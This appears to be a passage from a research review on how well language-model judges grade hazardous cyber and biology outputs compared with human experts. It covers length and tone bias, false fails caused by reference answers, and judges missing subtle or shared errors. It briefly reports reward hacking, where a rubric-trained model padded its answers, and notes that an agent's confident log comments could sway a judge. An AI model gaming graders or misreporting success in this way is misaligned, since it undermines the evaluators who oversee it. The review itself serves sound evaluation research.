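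The study used only one expert, so it has no measure of agreement between experts to compare the judge against. The disagreement among penetration testers in ScopeJudge suggests that a second expert could have given noticeably different scores, although the detailed checkpoints leave less room for interpretation. The 600 graded items are also less varied than their number suggests, because any problem with a checkpoint's wording affects all ten of its grades.

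The repair plans are particularly interesting because nobody had to carry them out before grading. But the headline figures combine planning with detection, so they don't show whether the judges were equally accurate on both. The judges also had a list of what the attackers had done. A grader of a new attack plan usually has no such list and has to work out whether each step would succeed.

### Better judges or easier grading?

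The results vary as much within cyber as between cyber and biology:

| Study | What the judge decided | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caldwell and colleagues, *PentestJudge* | yes-or-no criteria on three logs | no error rate for experts | best F1 0.83 |
| Caldwell and colleagues, *ScopeJudge* | whether each call left the scope | five per call | best F1 0.66, experts 0.78 |
| Caldwell and colleagues, *ScopeBench* | whether a run ever left the scope | five per run | F1 0.94, kappa about 0.74 |
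| Wang and colleagues | points for specific findings and repairs | one | weighted kappa 0.94 |

Better judges explain some of the gap between SecRespond and the weak results in FUSE, where GPT-4o mini scored chemical and biological outputs. But a strong judge is evidently not enough, because ScopeJudge tested models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, and none matched the average expert.

Judges seem to match experts more closely when the criteria are easier to check. SecRespond's judges looked for known facts in a report, while ScopeJudge's had to infer what a client's instructions allowed. The biology results also fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts on RAND's logs of DNA orders than on its written biology answers, though the logs may have been easier for other reasons. If ease of checking is the main reason, a judge that does well on cyber logs may still do badly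 on cyber plans.

The choice of outputs also makes some results look better. SecRespond covers 23 models whose average detection scores range from 52% to 79%, and its individual checkpoints include both complete misses and full successes. This wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. None of the studies used the same judges and equally detailed rubrics on both cyber and biological work, so they can't show how much each explanation contributes.

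### Attack plans that nobody carried out

There seems to be no published comparison of judges and experts on attack plans that nobody has carried out. Grading such a plan means predicting how a particular system would respond, including whether the software has the expected flaw and whether the defenders would notice the attack.

The nearest evidence is about agreement among experts. For *PentestEval* (2025), three penetration testers separately attacked the same test systems and scored the possible next steps by priority. Their scores agreed almost perfectly (alpha = 0.98). But all three had already carried out the attacks successfully, so they knew far more than someone who only reads a plan. Experts grading an untested plan would probably agree less.

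Cyber testers could fill this gap more easily than biologists. After experts and a judge grade an attack plan, the testers could carry it out several times on an isolated copy of the target and see whose grade better matched the results.

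## Do length and a confident tone raise the score?

Some judges prefer an answer after researchers have padded it, and several reject correct answers more often when the wording sounds unsure. These effects vary widely between judges, and nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary text such as summaries, trivia answers and job interviews. Models differ in how much they write and how confident they sound, so if a judge of hazardous plans rewards length or confidence, models that write longer or more confident plans will look more dangerous than they are.

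A judge has length bias if it gives an answer a higher score for extra length that adds no substance. It has tone bias if more or less confident wording changes the score when the content stays the same. Both are claims about cause, so the evidence has to show that rewording an answer without changing its content changes its score.

### Why a correlation can mislead

Longer answers often get higher scores because they are better. If one pupil answers the chromatography question with "too much solvent" and another also explains how to fix the problem, the second answer deserves more points.

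Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found a strong correlation between answer length and score, but no clear evidence of bias. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers with a rubric. For every judge, the median correlation between length and score within a question ranged from 0.60 to 0.74.

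Sonnet 5's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's, but the two models' average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Luna's average rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, although its answers stayed about the same length. Lin concludes that longer answers to the same question tend to cover more of the rubric, and that the judges give higher scores for this coverage.

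That seems plausible, but comparing two models doesn't hold the content of the answers fixed. If Sonnet 5's answers deserved 0.80 and their length added 0.075, the averages would look the same. No human examiner graded the answers, so nobody knows what scores they deserved. Many also scored close to full marks, so length couldn't have raised their scores much.

A weak correlation between length and score doesn't rule out length bias. In *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a judge checked image captions against itemized rubrics. The correlation was −0.08 for captions by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.17 for captions by Kimi K2.6, which the paper presents as resistance to length bias. But if the longer captions contained more mistakes, the judge could have rewarded length and still produced a correlation near zero.

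### Changing the style and keeping the content

A controlled edit is a cleaner test. Researchers change one feature of style in an answer that experts and a judge have already scored, then have both score the new version. They might pad the answer with repetition and general remarks, or remove its hedges, so that "the solvent was probably too high" becomes "the solvent was too high". Or they might add an exact figure with no basis, for example by telling the pupil to keep the solvent 7.35 mm below the spot.

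These invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, are averages over 50 answers:

| Version | Experts | Judge | Experts' change | Judge's change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | 6.5 | – | – | – |
| Padded | 5.8 | 7.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Hedges removed | 6.1 | 7.0 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| False precision added | 5.2 | 7.1 | −0.8 | +0.6 | +1.4 |

The last column compares the two changes:

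difference = (judge's new score − judge's original score) − (experts' new score − experts' original score)

The judge's offset of 0.5 on the original answers drops out, so a judge that is generous to everything doesn't look biased towards length.

The experts' scores are necessary because an edit can accidentally affect the content. Padding may obscure a crucial step, and a made-up figure is a new claim that deserves a lower score if it is wrong. The judge's error in the invented example is therefore larger than the 0.6 it added for false precision.

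With fifty answers, the test can detect only fairly large effects. If the judge's and the experts' score changes vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between their average changes is about ±0.4 points. The test would detect the effects of padding and false precision, but the effect of removing hedges would be borderline.

If padding raises the experts' scores as much as the judge's, comparing the two won't reveal the effect. Researchers can guard against this by checking separately that the edit didn't change the content. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), computer science graduate students checked 250 padded answers and 250 with altered sentiment for changes to facts and logic, with three students reviewing each answer. Domain experts would need to do this check for a hazardous plan, because a student may not notice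 when an added remark changes a protocol's instructions.

*BabelJudge* (2026) uses a cruder edit, lengthening an answer by repeating sentences from it. This edit hardly needs checking because it can't add anything new. But models seldom pad their answers this way, and a judge that detects repeated sentences might still give a higher score to an answer padded with a page of fluent background.

### What padding does

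Researchers have been concerned about length bias since the first large studies of language-model judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) credits Zheng and colleagues (2023) with showing that judges favour longer answers, among other biases. Ye and colleagues (2024) later measured twelve types of bias, including reactions to emotional wording and to signs of authority.

More recent judges differ from one another. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call a tie or slightly prefer the shorter answer. Soumik ran a similar test on formatting, presenting the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which can add headings, bullet points and bold type.

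| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Each number is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one. Llama's +0.44 means that, across 50 pairs, it chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one. Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be due to chance, because its score of −0.12 is compatible with zero unless it called about four-fifths of the pairs ties.

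A judge can reward filler and still detect missing material. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, every judge preferred the complete version in at least 88% of 25 pairs.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, which may have led the two Gemini judges to favor them, though that wouldn't explain Llama's preference. The pairwise comparison is a larger problem for testers of hazardous plans. A judge may prefer the longer of two equivalent answers when it sees them side by side, yet give both the same score separately. Soumik's numbers therefore don't show how many points padding would add to a protocol's score.

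Tapwal and colleagues tested much smaller judges, five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, the judges compared two summaries that had the same meaning and were written by the same model. Adding redundant text to one summary moved 4 to 11 percentage points of the verdicts towards it. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the differences between judges may be due to chance.

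The judges' explanations also changed, with between 30% and 55% of them echoing the padding, for example by treating it as useful detail. A tester who checks a grade by reading the explanation would therefore find a seemingly good reason for the grade.

### Hedges hurt more than certainty helps

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) is the best test of tone. Its setup is also relatively close to how testers grade hazardous plans, because the judge sees one answer at a time along with a reference answer. The study took 2,000 answers to general-knowledge questions and made versions with epistemic markers, which are words that signal certainty ("I am confident that") or doubt ("I'm not sure, but"). People checked that the edited answers were natural and labelled whether they were correct.

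The table covers 844 correct answers by GPT-4 and gives the percentage that each judge accepted:

| Judge | No marker | Certainty added | Doubt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Markers of doubt raised the share of correct answers that GPT-4o wrongly failed from about 7% to 26%. They also raised the share of GPT-4's 156 wrong answers that it rejected from 82.1% to 88.6%. Together, these figures mean that GPT-4o passed about 81% of the answers without markers and 64% of the same answers with markers of doubt, which would have lowered a model's measured accuracy by 17 points.

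Adding expressions of certainty to these correct answers didn't raise acceptance for any of the five judges, and slightly lowered it for most. So confident wording helps a model little, but hedging may greatly reduce how often its answers are accepted. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted hedged answers slightly more often, so testers can't assume that every judge penalizes hedging.

Tone can also reverse a ranking. In a pairwise test with Llama 3 70B as the judge, the stronger of two OpenAI models won 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to its answers, it won 22.8%.

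Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, found a penalty for hedging as well. They wrote hedged and confident versions of answers to 100 job-interview questions and checked by hand that the meaning was the same. Seven open models scored them with a five-point rubric. Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, which is 20% lower. (The abstract's figure of 25.6% seems to come from dividing the gap by the lower score.)

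An employer may reasonably care how a candidate communicates, so some of that penalty could be legitimate. It could also be legitimate to penalize a few hedges in a hazardous plan. "This step may need repeating" is useful advice, but experts might reasonably give a lower score to "one of these two methods should work" because leaving the reader to choose makes the plan harder to follow.

For the small judges that Tapwal and colleagues tested, rewriting a summary in a more assertive tone shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 points, about as much as padding did. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on trivia answers, because an assertive rewrite can remove hedges as well as add certainty. None of these studies tested false precision, such as a made-up temperature or quantity, which seems more likely than a phrase like "I am confident" to make a weak protocol look expert.

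### Chemists and a judge on the same answers

An early chemistry study suggests what can happen when style favors one answer and accuracy favors another. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 alone with ChemCrow, an agent that combined GPT-4 with 18 chemistry tools, on tasks such as planning syntheses and designing molecules. Expert chemists scored the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion, and another copy of GPT-4 graded them in the role of a teacher.

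The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on harder tasks. Plain GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks that it could largely answer from memory. But the judge rated plain GPT-4 higher on average. Bran and colleagues explain that the judge typically based its grades on how fluent and complete the answers appeared, although the chemists found factual errors in them. They also suggest that a model that doesn't know enough to answer a question doesn't know enough to grade the answers either.

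The two explanations are compatible, since a judge that can't check the chemistry has little besides style to grade. But the experiment can't show how much style contributed, because the answers differed in both wording and content. The instructions also differed. The judge had to grade whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall reasoning was right, while the chemists gave a separate score for correct chemistry. A controlled experiment would rewrite ChemCrow's answers in GPT-4's fluent style and test whether the judge's scores changed.

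GPT-4 is now more than three years old, so the result is weak evidence of how often today's judges would make the same mistake. It is still a useful example because the same answers scored high for fluency and low for accuracy.

### Do detailed rubrics solve the problem?

A judge that has to check for specific items should have less opportunity to reward style. Lin's results support this for length, subject to the reservations about that comparison. They also suggest that the official reference answers matter more than the rest of the rubric. When Lin removed the scoring criteria but kept the reference answers, the judges' reliability hardly changed. Without the reference answers, reliability fell sharply and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks. Lin did not pad any answers under these conditions, so it isn't clear whether length bias would have appeared without the reference answers.

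General grading criteria may increase the effect of length and tone. When Tapwal and colleagues told their judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, padding shifted the verdicts by 9 to 14 points, compared with 4 to 11 without the criteria. An assertive tone had a similar effect. Perhaps the criteria reward padded text for looking more complete and assertive text for looking more fluent. This result may not apply to RAND's checklists for biology answers, which are much more specific.

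Giving the judge a reference answer doesn't reliably prevent tone bias either. GPT-4o had a reference answer for every trivia question and still rejected many correct answers that contained hedges.

Even specific rubrics can reward length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a model trained with rewards for satisfying rubrics. During training, its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the items that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with meeting items that required something, such as an error, to be absent. The paper doesn't claim that the rubrics caused the growth.

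The longer answers did contain more of the required items, so their higher scores aren't strictly length bias. But they also made more claims, any of which could be wrong. A pupil could list every possible cause of a failed chromatography experiment and earn the point for naming the right one, without knowing which it was. A rubric for hazardous plans has the same weakness if it only counts what a plan mentions. One remedy is the rule in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), where any safety-critical error reduces the score to zero.

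Making the judge quote its evidence looks more promising. In another condition of the experiment by Tapwal and colleagues, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, citing supporting passages, and then had to base its scores on those notes alone. Padding and assertive wording then each shifted the verdicts by at most 2 points.

Part of this improvement came from ties. Judges that quoted evidence first called 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs ties, but almost never called ties when they simply picked a winner. A tie is the right verdict for two equivalent summaries, but the experiment doesn't show whether judges using this method would also call ties when summaries differ slightly. Testers could adapt the method to pointwise grading by requiring a quotation for every rubric item. This might also have helped with the petunia protocols, where the judge occasionally gave credit for information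 that wasn't there.

### Instructions and corrections for length

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length and tone, but none of the studies cited here isolates the effect of telling it to ignore length. Soumik recommends telling judges to disregard formatting, or giving all answers the same format, but neither is among the strategies in the study. Reasoning step by step reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. No strategy reduced length bias for every judge.

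Results for tone are similar. The study of epistemic markers tried several prompting methods, and some reduced the effect without removing it. Kharchenko and colleagues tested three ways of reducing the penalty for hedging. The gap shrank overall, but some models remained biased or became more so. An instruction takes little effort to add and is worth including, as long as testers check with edited answers that it works on their own judge.

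Another approach is to correct the scores afterwards. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 method that uses regression to estimate how length affects a judge's choices, then removes that effect when calculating how often a model wins. The corrected rankings were closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The clinical benchmark instead adjusts individual scores, lowering them for answers longer than the median length of ten models' answers and raising them for shorter ones.

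Such a correction can remove credit for real quality along with the bias. Suppose a 1,500-word protocol deserves one point more than a 1,000-word protocol because it includes an essential step that the shorter one leaves out. If the correction takes off one point per 500 words, both get the same score. The paper on talkative chatbots also cites an analysis in which longer answers won mainly because they contained more information. A regression with separate length terms for the judge and the experts, as Dubois and colleagues propose, is safer because it corrects only for the length effect that the experts don't share.

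In dangerous-capability tests, an excessive correction would make a model look less capable than it is. It therefore seems better to report both the original and corrected scores, and to investigate when they fall on different sides of a threshold.

### Are people any better?

People also react to style, so a model judge doesn't have to be neutral to match them. The evidence suggests they react less than many model judges do, at least to tone and formatting. In the study of epistemic markers, human graders were 87.3% accurate on 100 trivia answers without markers, 87.3% with markers of certainty and 87.0% with markers of doubt. Each version went to a different group of three people, so the study could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have shown a drop like GPT-4o's.

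Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs that differed in formatting. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time and was about as neutral as the people.

The results for length are mixed. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B's scores correlated with length less strongly than human scores did on one set of essays, and more strongly on another. The paper attributes the first result to a human tendency to confuse length with quality, but these are again correlations, and the longer essays may have been better.

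None of these people were domain experts grading specialised plans. A biologist who knows the technique may find padding irritating, while one less familiar with it may take the extra text as a sign of competence. If experts do reward length, a model judge that also rewards it will agree with them closely, and comparing their scores won't reveal that both are wrong.

### What this means for hazardous plans

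None of the controlled edits in these studies involved weapons-relevant or cyber outputs, so they can't show how much style changes the score of a hazardous plan. They do show that some judges score the same content differently when the wording changes, and nothing suggests that this would stop when the topic is biology. The effect could be larger if the judge knows too little to check the substance, or smaller if it has a specific rubric and a good reference answer. Most of the judges tested are from 2024 and 2025, and the direction of the effect varied even among those.

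Length is harder to separate from substance in a protocol than in a trivia answer. Extra detail about a step may be what a novice needs, but a longer protocol also has more places for a mistake that would make it fail. The length of an agent's action log mostly reflects how many steps the agent took, but the log can also include the agent's own comments. If those comments confidently claim success, they might sway a judge that doesn't check the result of the command.

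Style could distort comparisons with human thresholds. If experts write short, cautious answers and a model writes long, assured ones, a judge that prefers length and confidence would favour the model. If new models write more than old ones, part of an apparent rise in capability could come from length. Differences in style between model families might also contribute to self-preference, such as the higher harm scores that GPT-4o-mini gave to GPT models in FUSE.

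Testers could fairly easily measure how length and a confident tone affect scores by editing answers they already hold, since repeating sentences or removing hedges adds no dangerous information to a plan. The judge can then grade thousands of edited answers cheaply, and experts need to grade only a sample of the original and edited pairs to confirm that the edits didn't change the quality.

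## Can a judge catch subtle errors in work beyond its own knowledge?

A judge that can't solve a problem usually struggles to tell a sound solution from one with a subtle error, unless it has a reference answer. Reference answers help a great deal, but they also lead judges to reject correct work that uses a different method. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and from models that are one or more generations old, so it is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes judges make than to how often current judges make them.

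### Matching, checking and noticing what is missing

A judge can grade an output by matching it to a reference answer, checking its claims against the judge's own knowledge, or noticing that a necessary step is missing. The chromatography question shows how much these tasks differ.

People can match answers to a reference outside their own field. If the reference answer says that the solvent covered the spot, and a model writes that the liquid came up past the dot of leaf extract, a grader who has never heard of chromatography can see that the two mean the same. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, had two of its authors, who had no specialised legal training, grade models' answers using the official answers and the relevant documents. Their kappa was 0.88.

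Even a small model can learn to tell whether a short answer matches a reference. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes one trained on a larger language model's judgements of whether answers matched. Eleven people checked a sample of those judgements and agreed with 97.5% of them. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, mathematics and finding information in a text, so the answers were much easier to compare than two protocols would be.

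Checking an answer takes more knowledge than comparing it with a reference answer. Suppose the answer correctly identifies the solvent level as the problem but also tells the pupil to mark the starting line in ink, so that it is easier to see. Ink can dissolve in the solvent and run up the paper with the pigments. The reference answer doesn't mention the line, so the judge has to know what solvents do to ink to catch the mistake.

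Omissions are even harder to catch, because every sentence in the answer can be true. If the answer never tells the pupil to let the new spot dry before using the strip, the judge has to work out what a complete procedure contains and then notice that this step is missing.

With a rubric, a judge can do both of these jobs by matching the plan against a list of items. Applying an item such as "tells the pupil to let the spot dry" takes no chemistry, but the rubric covers only the steps and mistakes that its writer foresaw. Current judges apply itemised criteria well. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) tested assistants that serve groups of people. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, agreed with the majority of three annotators on 89.3% of criteria, while pairs of annotators agreed on 89.8%, though this grading required no specialist knowledge.

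### Why reference answers cause false fails

If the reference answer to a chromatography problem is to use less solvent, accepting an answer that moves the spot up instead requires knowing that only the distance between the spot and the liquid matters. When an output differs from the reference, the judge can't rely on matching alone and needs the knowledge that the reference was supposed to replace.

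In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge was too strict. It wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. The human raters considered 72% of the answers correct, so the judge failed 15% of the correct answers and passed about 3% of the incorrect ones. *The Culture Within* (2026) found a similar imbalance when two judges checked whether answers agreed with a documented cultural norm. One judge differed from the human annotators on 15 of 105 labels and was stricter on 13 of them. The other differed on 14 and was stricter on 12.

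Some of these false fails came from alternative routes, and others came from the legal judge failing answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than the reference. In the petunia task, the judge made the opposite mistake and accepted a generic vector where the rubric required a specific one. A judge's strictness about vague answers therefore seems to depend on the model and the prompt, as well as on whether it has a reference.

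A judge could wrongly fail workable hazardous plans more often as the tested models improve, because a more capable model can find routes that the experts never wrote down. If a quarter of the workable plans used such routes and the judge failed them all, it could pass at most 75% of workable plans, even if it graded the rest correctly. Test designers can reduce the problem by writing down what any successful route must achieve. For the chromatography experiment, the criterion "the liquid stays below the spot" covers both fixes, while "use less solvent" covers only one.

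### Is checking a plan easier than writing one?

Confidence in judges often rests on the idea that it is easier to check work than to produce it. The argument goes as follows:

1. A judge only has to decide whether a given plan would work. It doesn't have to write one.
2. Recognising a correct solution takes less skill than finding it.
3. Hazardous plans are like other problems in this respect.
4. A judge can therefore grade plans that it couldn't have written, including those of stronger models.

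The first premise describes the judge's task, and the second is true of some problems. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. Checking is easy because a short procedure gives the right result whoever carries it out. The same is true of running a program on test cases or giving a formal proof to proof-checking software.

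The third premise is the weak one. A protocol written in prose has no such procedure short of carrying it out, so the judge has to predict what each step would do. Even experts find this hard. In SciPredict, they correctly predicted only about 20% of experimental results.

The writer of a plan also has an advantage over its judge, because the writer can keep to techniques it knows, while the judge has to assess whatever techniques the writer chose. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the judge has a 95% chance of knowing enough to assess each one. If these chances are independent, the judge can assess the whole plan only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

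A judge can catch some errors in work beyond its own knowledge, because recognising a fact is often easier than recalling it. Some errors also take little specialist knowledge to spot, such as two steps that contradict each other or a material that the plan uses but never lists. This may partly explain why cheaper models could grade a stronger agent fairly well in *PentestJudge*, although the logs there also recorded what each command had done.

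### Testing judges on questions they can't answer

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared how well models judge answers with how well they solve the same problems. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers, including college-level exam questions and programming problems, several times each. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right on some tries and wrong on others, and for each one paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge could tell little from their style about which was correct.

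This produced 350 pairs of answers. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and had to pick the correct answer. A judge was marked wrong on a pair if its two verdicts contradicted each other or were both ties.

The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved and the percentage of pairs that it judged correctly:

| Model | Knowledge: solved | Knowledge: judged | Maths: solved | Maths: judged | Coding: solved | Coding: judged |
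|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 50.7 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 49.4 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Checking was easier than solving in maths but harder than solving in coding. Programs are among the easiest things to check when the checker can run them, which is why the second premise holds for code. These judges could only read the programs, so they lost that advantage. With only 42 coding pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain, but all four models show it.

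On the knowledge questions, which are the closest to specialist plans, GPT-4o and Claude were only slightly more accurate at judging answers than at solving the problems. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge answers is closely related to its ability to solve the problems.

The two percentages aren't strictly comparable. A solver picks from up to ten options on a knowledge question, while a judge picks from two, so a similar percentage may be less impressive for a judge. The scoring rule further complicates the comparison, because a judge that guessed once per pair and kept its guess would score 50%, while one that guessed afresh each time would score 25%. GPT-4o's solving score was also bound to be middling, because Tan and colleagues selected questions that it answered inconsistently. The other three models' results don't have this problem.

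Models that reason at length before answering did much better, but their results varied by subject. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini judged 100% of the coding pairs and 89.8% of the reasoning puzzles correctly, but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs. Careful reasoning can largely replace running a short program, because the code determines the result. It helps less when the judge lacks a fact, such as whether a reagent survives a particular temperature. Judge models have become much more knowledgeable since then, but the models whose plans they grade have also become more knowledgeable.

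In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2026) had people label whether models' answers were correct, mostly on business and finance questions. Without a correct reference answer, judges agreed closely with the human labels mainly on questions they could answer themselves. Giving judges reference answers written by experts largely solved this problem.

The published labels also show that some answers are hard for people to assess. One answer about deferred tax received one "Correct" and two "Not sure" labels. A judge that must choose between right and wrong can't report that doubt, so testers may want to add a "not sure" option and send the answers it marks that way to an expert.

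### Judges on professional work

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For 25 questions in each field, GPT-4 and that field's experts chose the better of two answers by different OpenAI models.

| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
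| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |

Graders who chose at random would agree half the time, so the judge's agreement was 10 to 14 points above chance, compared with 22 to 25 points for the experts. Telling the judge to act as an expert added 4 points in each field, but with 25 questions that is probably only one changed verdict.

In the cases that Szymanski and colleagues describe, experts rejected answers that gave misleading nutritional advice or suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4, the judge, often overlooked such harm, and it also failed to notice when an answer left out something essential. Its explanations tended to repeat whichever details in the answer fitted the instructions.

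Studies of legal work have had mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examiners expected more than 90% on the multiple-choice part, but three models, including GPT-4.1, scored between 70 and 74 points. Another model's grades for the exam differed substantially from the examining committee's.

*LEXam* (2025) is more favourable to judges. Three experts with Swiss law degrees and a group of model judges scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. The researchers left out one expert at a time and tested whether that expert or the judges came closer to the average of the other two. The judges passed this test against all three experts. But the experts' own scores typically differed by almost 2 points, so the test wasn't very demanding. When experts vary that much, a judge can do well by giving sensible middling scores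 and still miss an error that makes an answer wrong.

Completeness may also be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had models analyse cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predict the outcome. Across 60 analyses, comprehensiveness scores had almost no correlation with whether the prediction was correct (r = 0.08). A judge that can't check the law would learn little about whether a prediction is right from how comprehensive the analysis is.

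There is less evidence on current models. GPT-5.6 Sol matched people on itemised criteria that needed no specialist knowledge. In *ScopeJudge*, where judges had to infer what a client's instructions allowed, no judge, including Claude Opus 4.8, did as well as the average penetration tester. Both results are consistent with judges being better at applying explicit criteria than at supplying professional knowledge, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to establish this.

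### Finding errors that researchers inserted

Researchers can test error detection directly by adding a mistake to a sound protocol. Because they know what the mistake is, the test doesn't depend on an expert noticing it. Shanghai AI Lab's technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) includes results on 800 such cases from BioLP-Bench. The model has to identify the change that would make a biological protocol fail and ignore changes that wouldn't.

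The report also gives results for ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test in which a described experiment has gone wrong and the model picks the fix. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 38.4 | 79.0 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.0 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.3 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9 | 76.9 |
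| GPT-4o | 14.9 | 54.6 |

Two models found more of the inserted errors than the experts did, but even the best model missed more than half. The experts, who had at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some laboratory experience, missed more than 60%. Specialists might do better. If experts miss this many errors when they know there is one to find, their grades will also contain false passes.

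Choosing a fix from a list, as ProtocolQA requires, is evidently a different skill from finding an error. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest ProtocolQA score of any model in the report but found fewer than half as many inserted errors as o4-mini. A tester who picks a judge by its ProtocolQA score could therefore end up with one that is poor at finding errors.

GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model from September 2026, beat the expert threshold on one of OpenAI's two open-ended troubleshooting tests but scored only 41% on the other, the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. DeepSeek-R1 scored far higher in 2025 on a test that let it pick an answer instead of writing one. Refusals may explain part of that difference. Because the tests differ, Astra's results can't show how much models have improved at finding inserted errors.

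BioLP-Bench uses a language-model judge that compares each response with the original and altered passages, so the judge only has to match texts, not find the error itself.

### Looking for an error and noticing one

A high score on BioLP-Bench wouldn't prove that a model is a good judge, because the model is told that the protocol contains a fatal error and can keep looking until it finds the most suspicious step. A judge grading a plan isn't told whether it contains an error, so it can stop looking as soon as the plan seems reasonable. It may also have to score several qualities at once.

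BioLP-Bench also doesn't measure false alarms on sound protocols, because every protocol in it contains an error. A model that always names one step as the fatal error would get credit on the test whenever it named the right one, but as a judge it would fail every workable plan.

Telling a judge to look for a fatal error may therefore make it fail more good plans as well as more flawed ones. To find out whether the instruction is worth using, testers could take sound, harmless protocols and insert a fatal error into half of them. The judge would grade them all with its usual prompt, without being told that any had been altered, and then again with an instruction to look for errors. For each prompt, the testers could report the share of altered protocols the judge failed and the share of unaltered ones it passed.

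Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When a researcher changes a quantity in a published protocol and leaves the rest as it was, the altered step may no longer fit with the others. A model that gets a technique wrong can write a whole plan based on that error, with steps that are all consistent with each other.

### When the judge has learned the same mistake

Language models learn from much of the same public text, so a judge may have learned the same false claim as the model it grades. For example, many classroom instructions for paper chromatography call for water as the solvent, because the usual experiment separates the colours in felt-tip pens. But spinach pigments hardly dissolve in water. If a model overgeneralises from those instructions and recommends water for spinach, a judge that learned from them may approve the mistake.

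Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Their starting point is a statistic called error consistency, which works like kappa:

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap is the share of questions that the judge and the tested model both get right or both get wrong. Suppose each answers 80% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, for an expected overlap of 68%. If instead they are both right on 72% and both wrong on 12%, the overlap is 84% and the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

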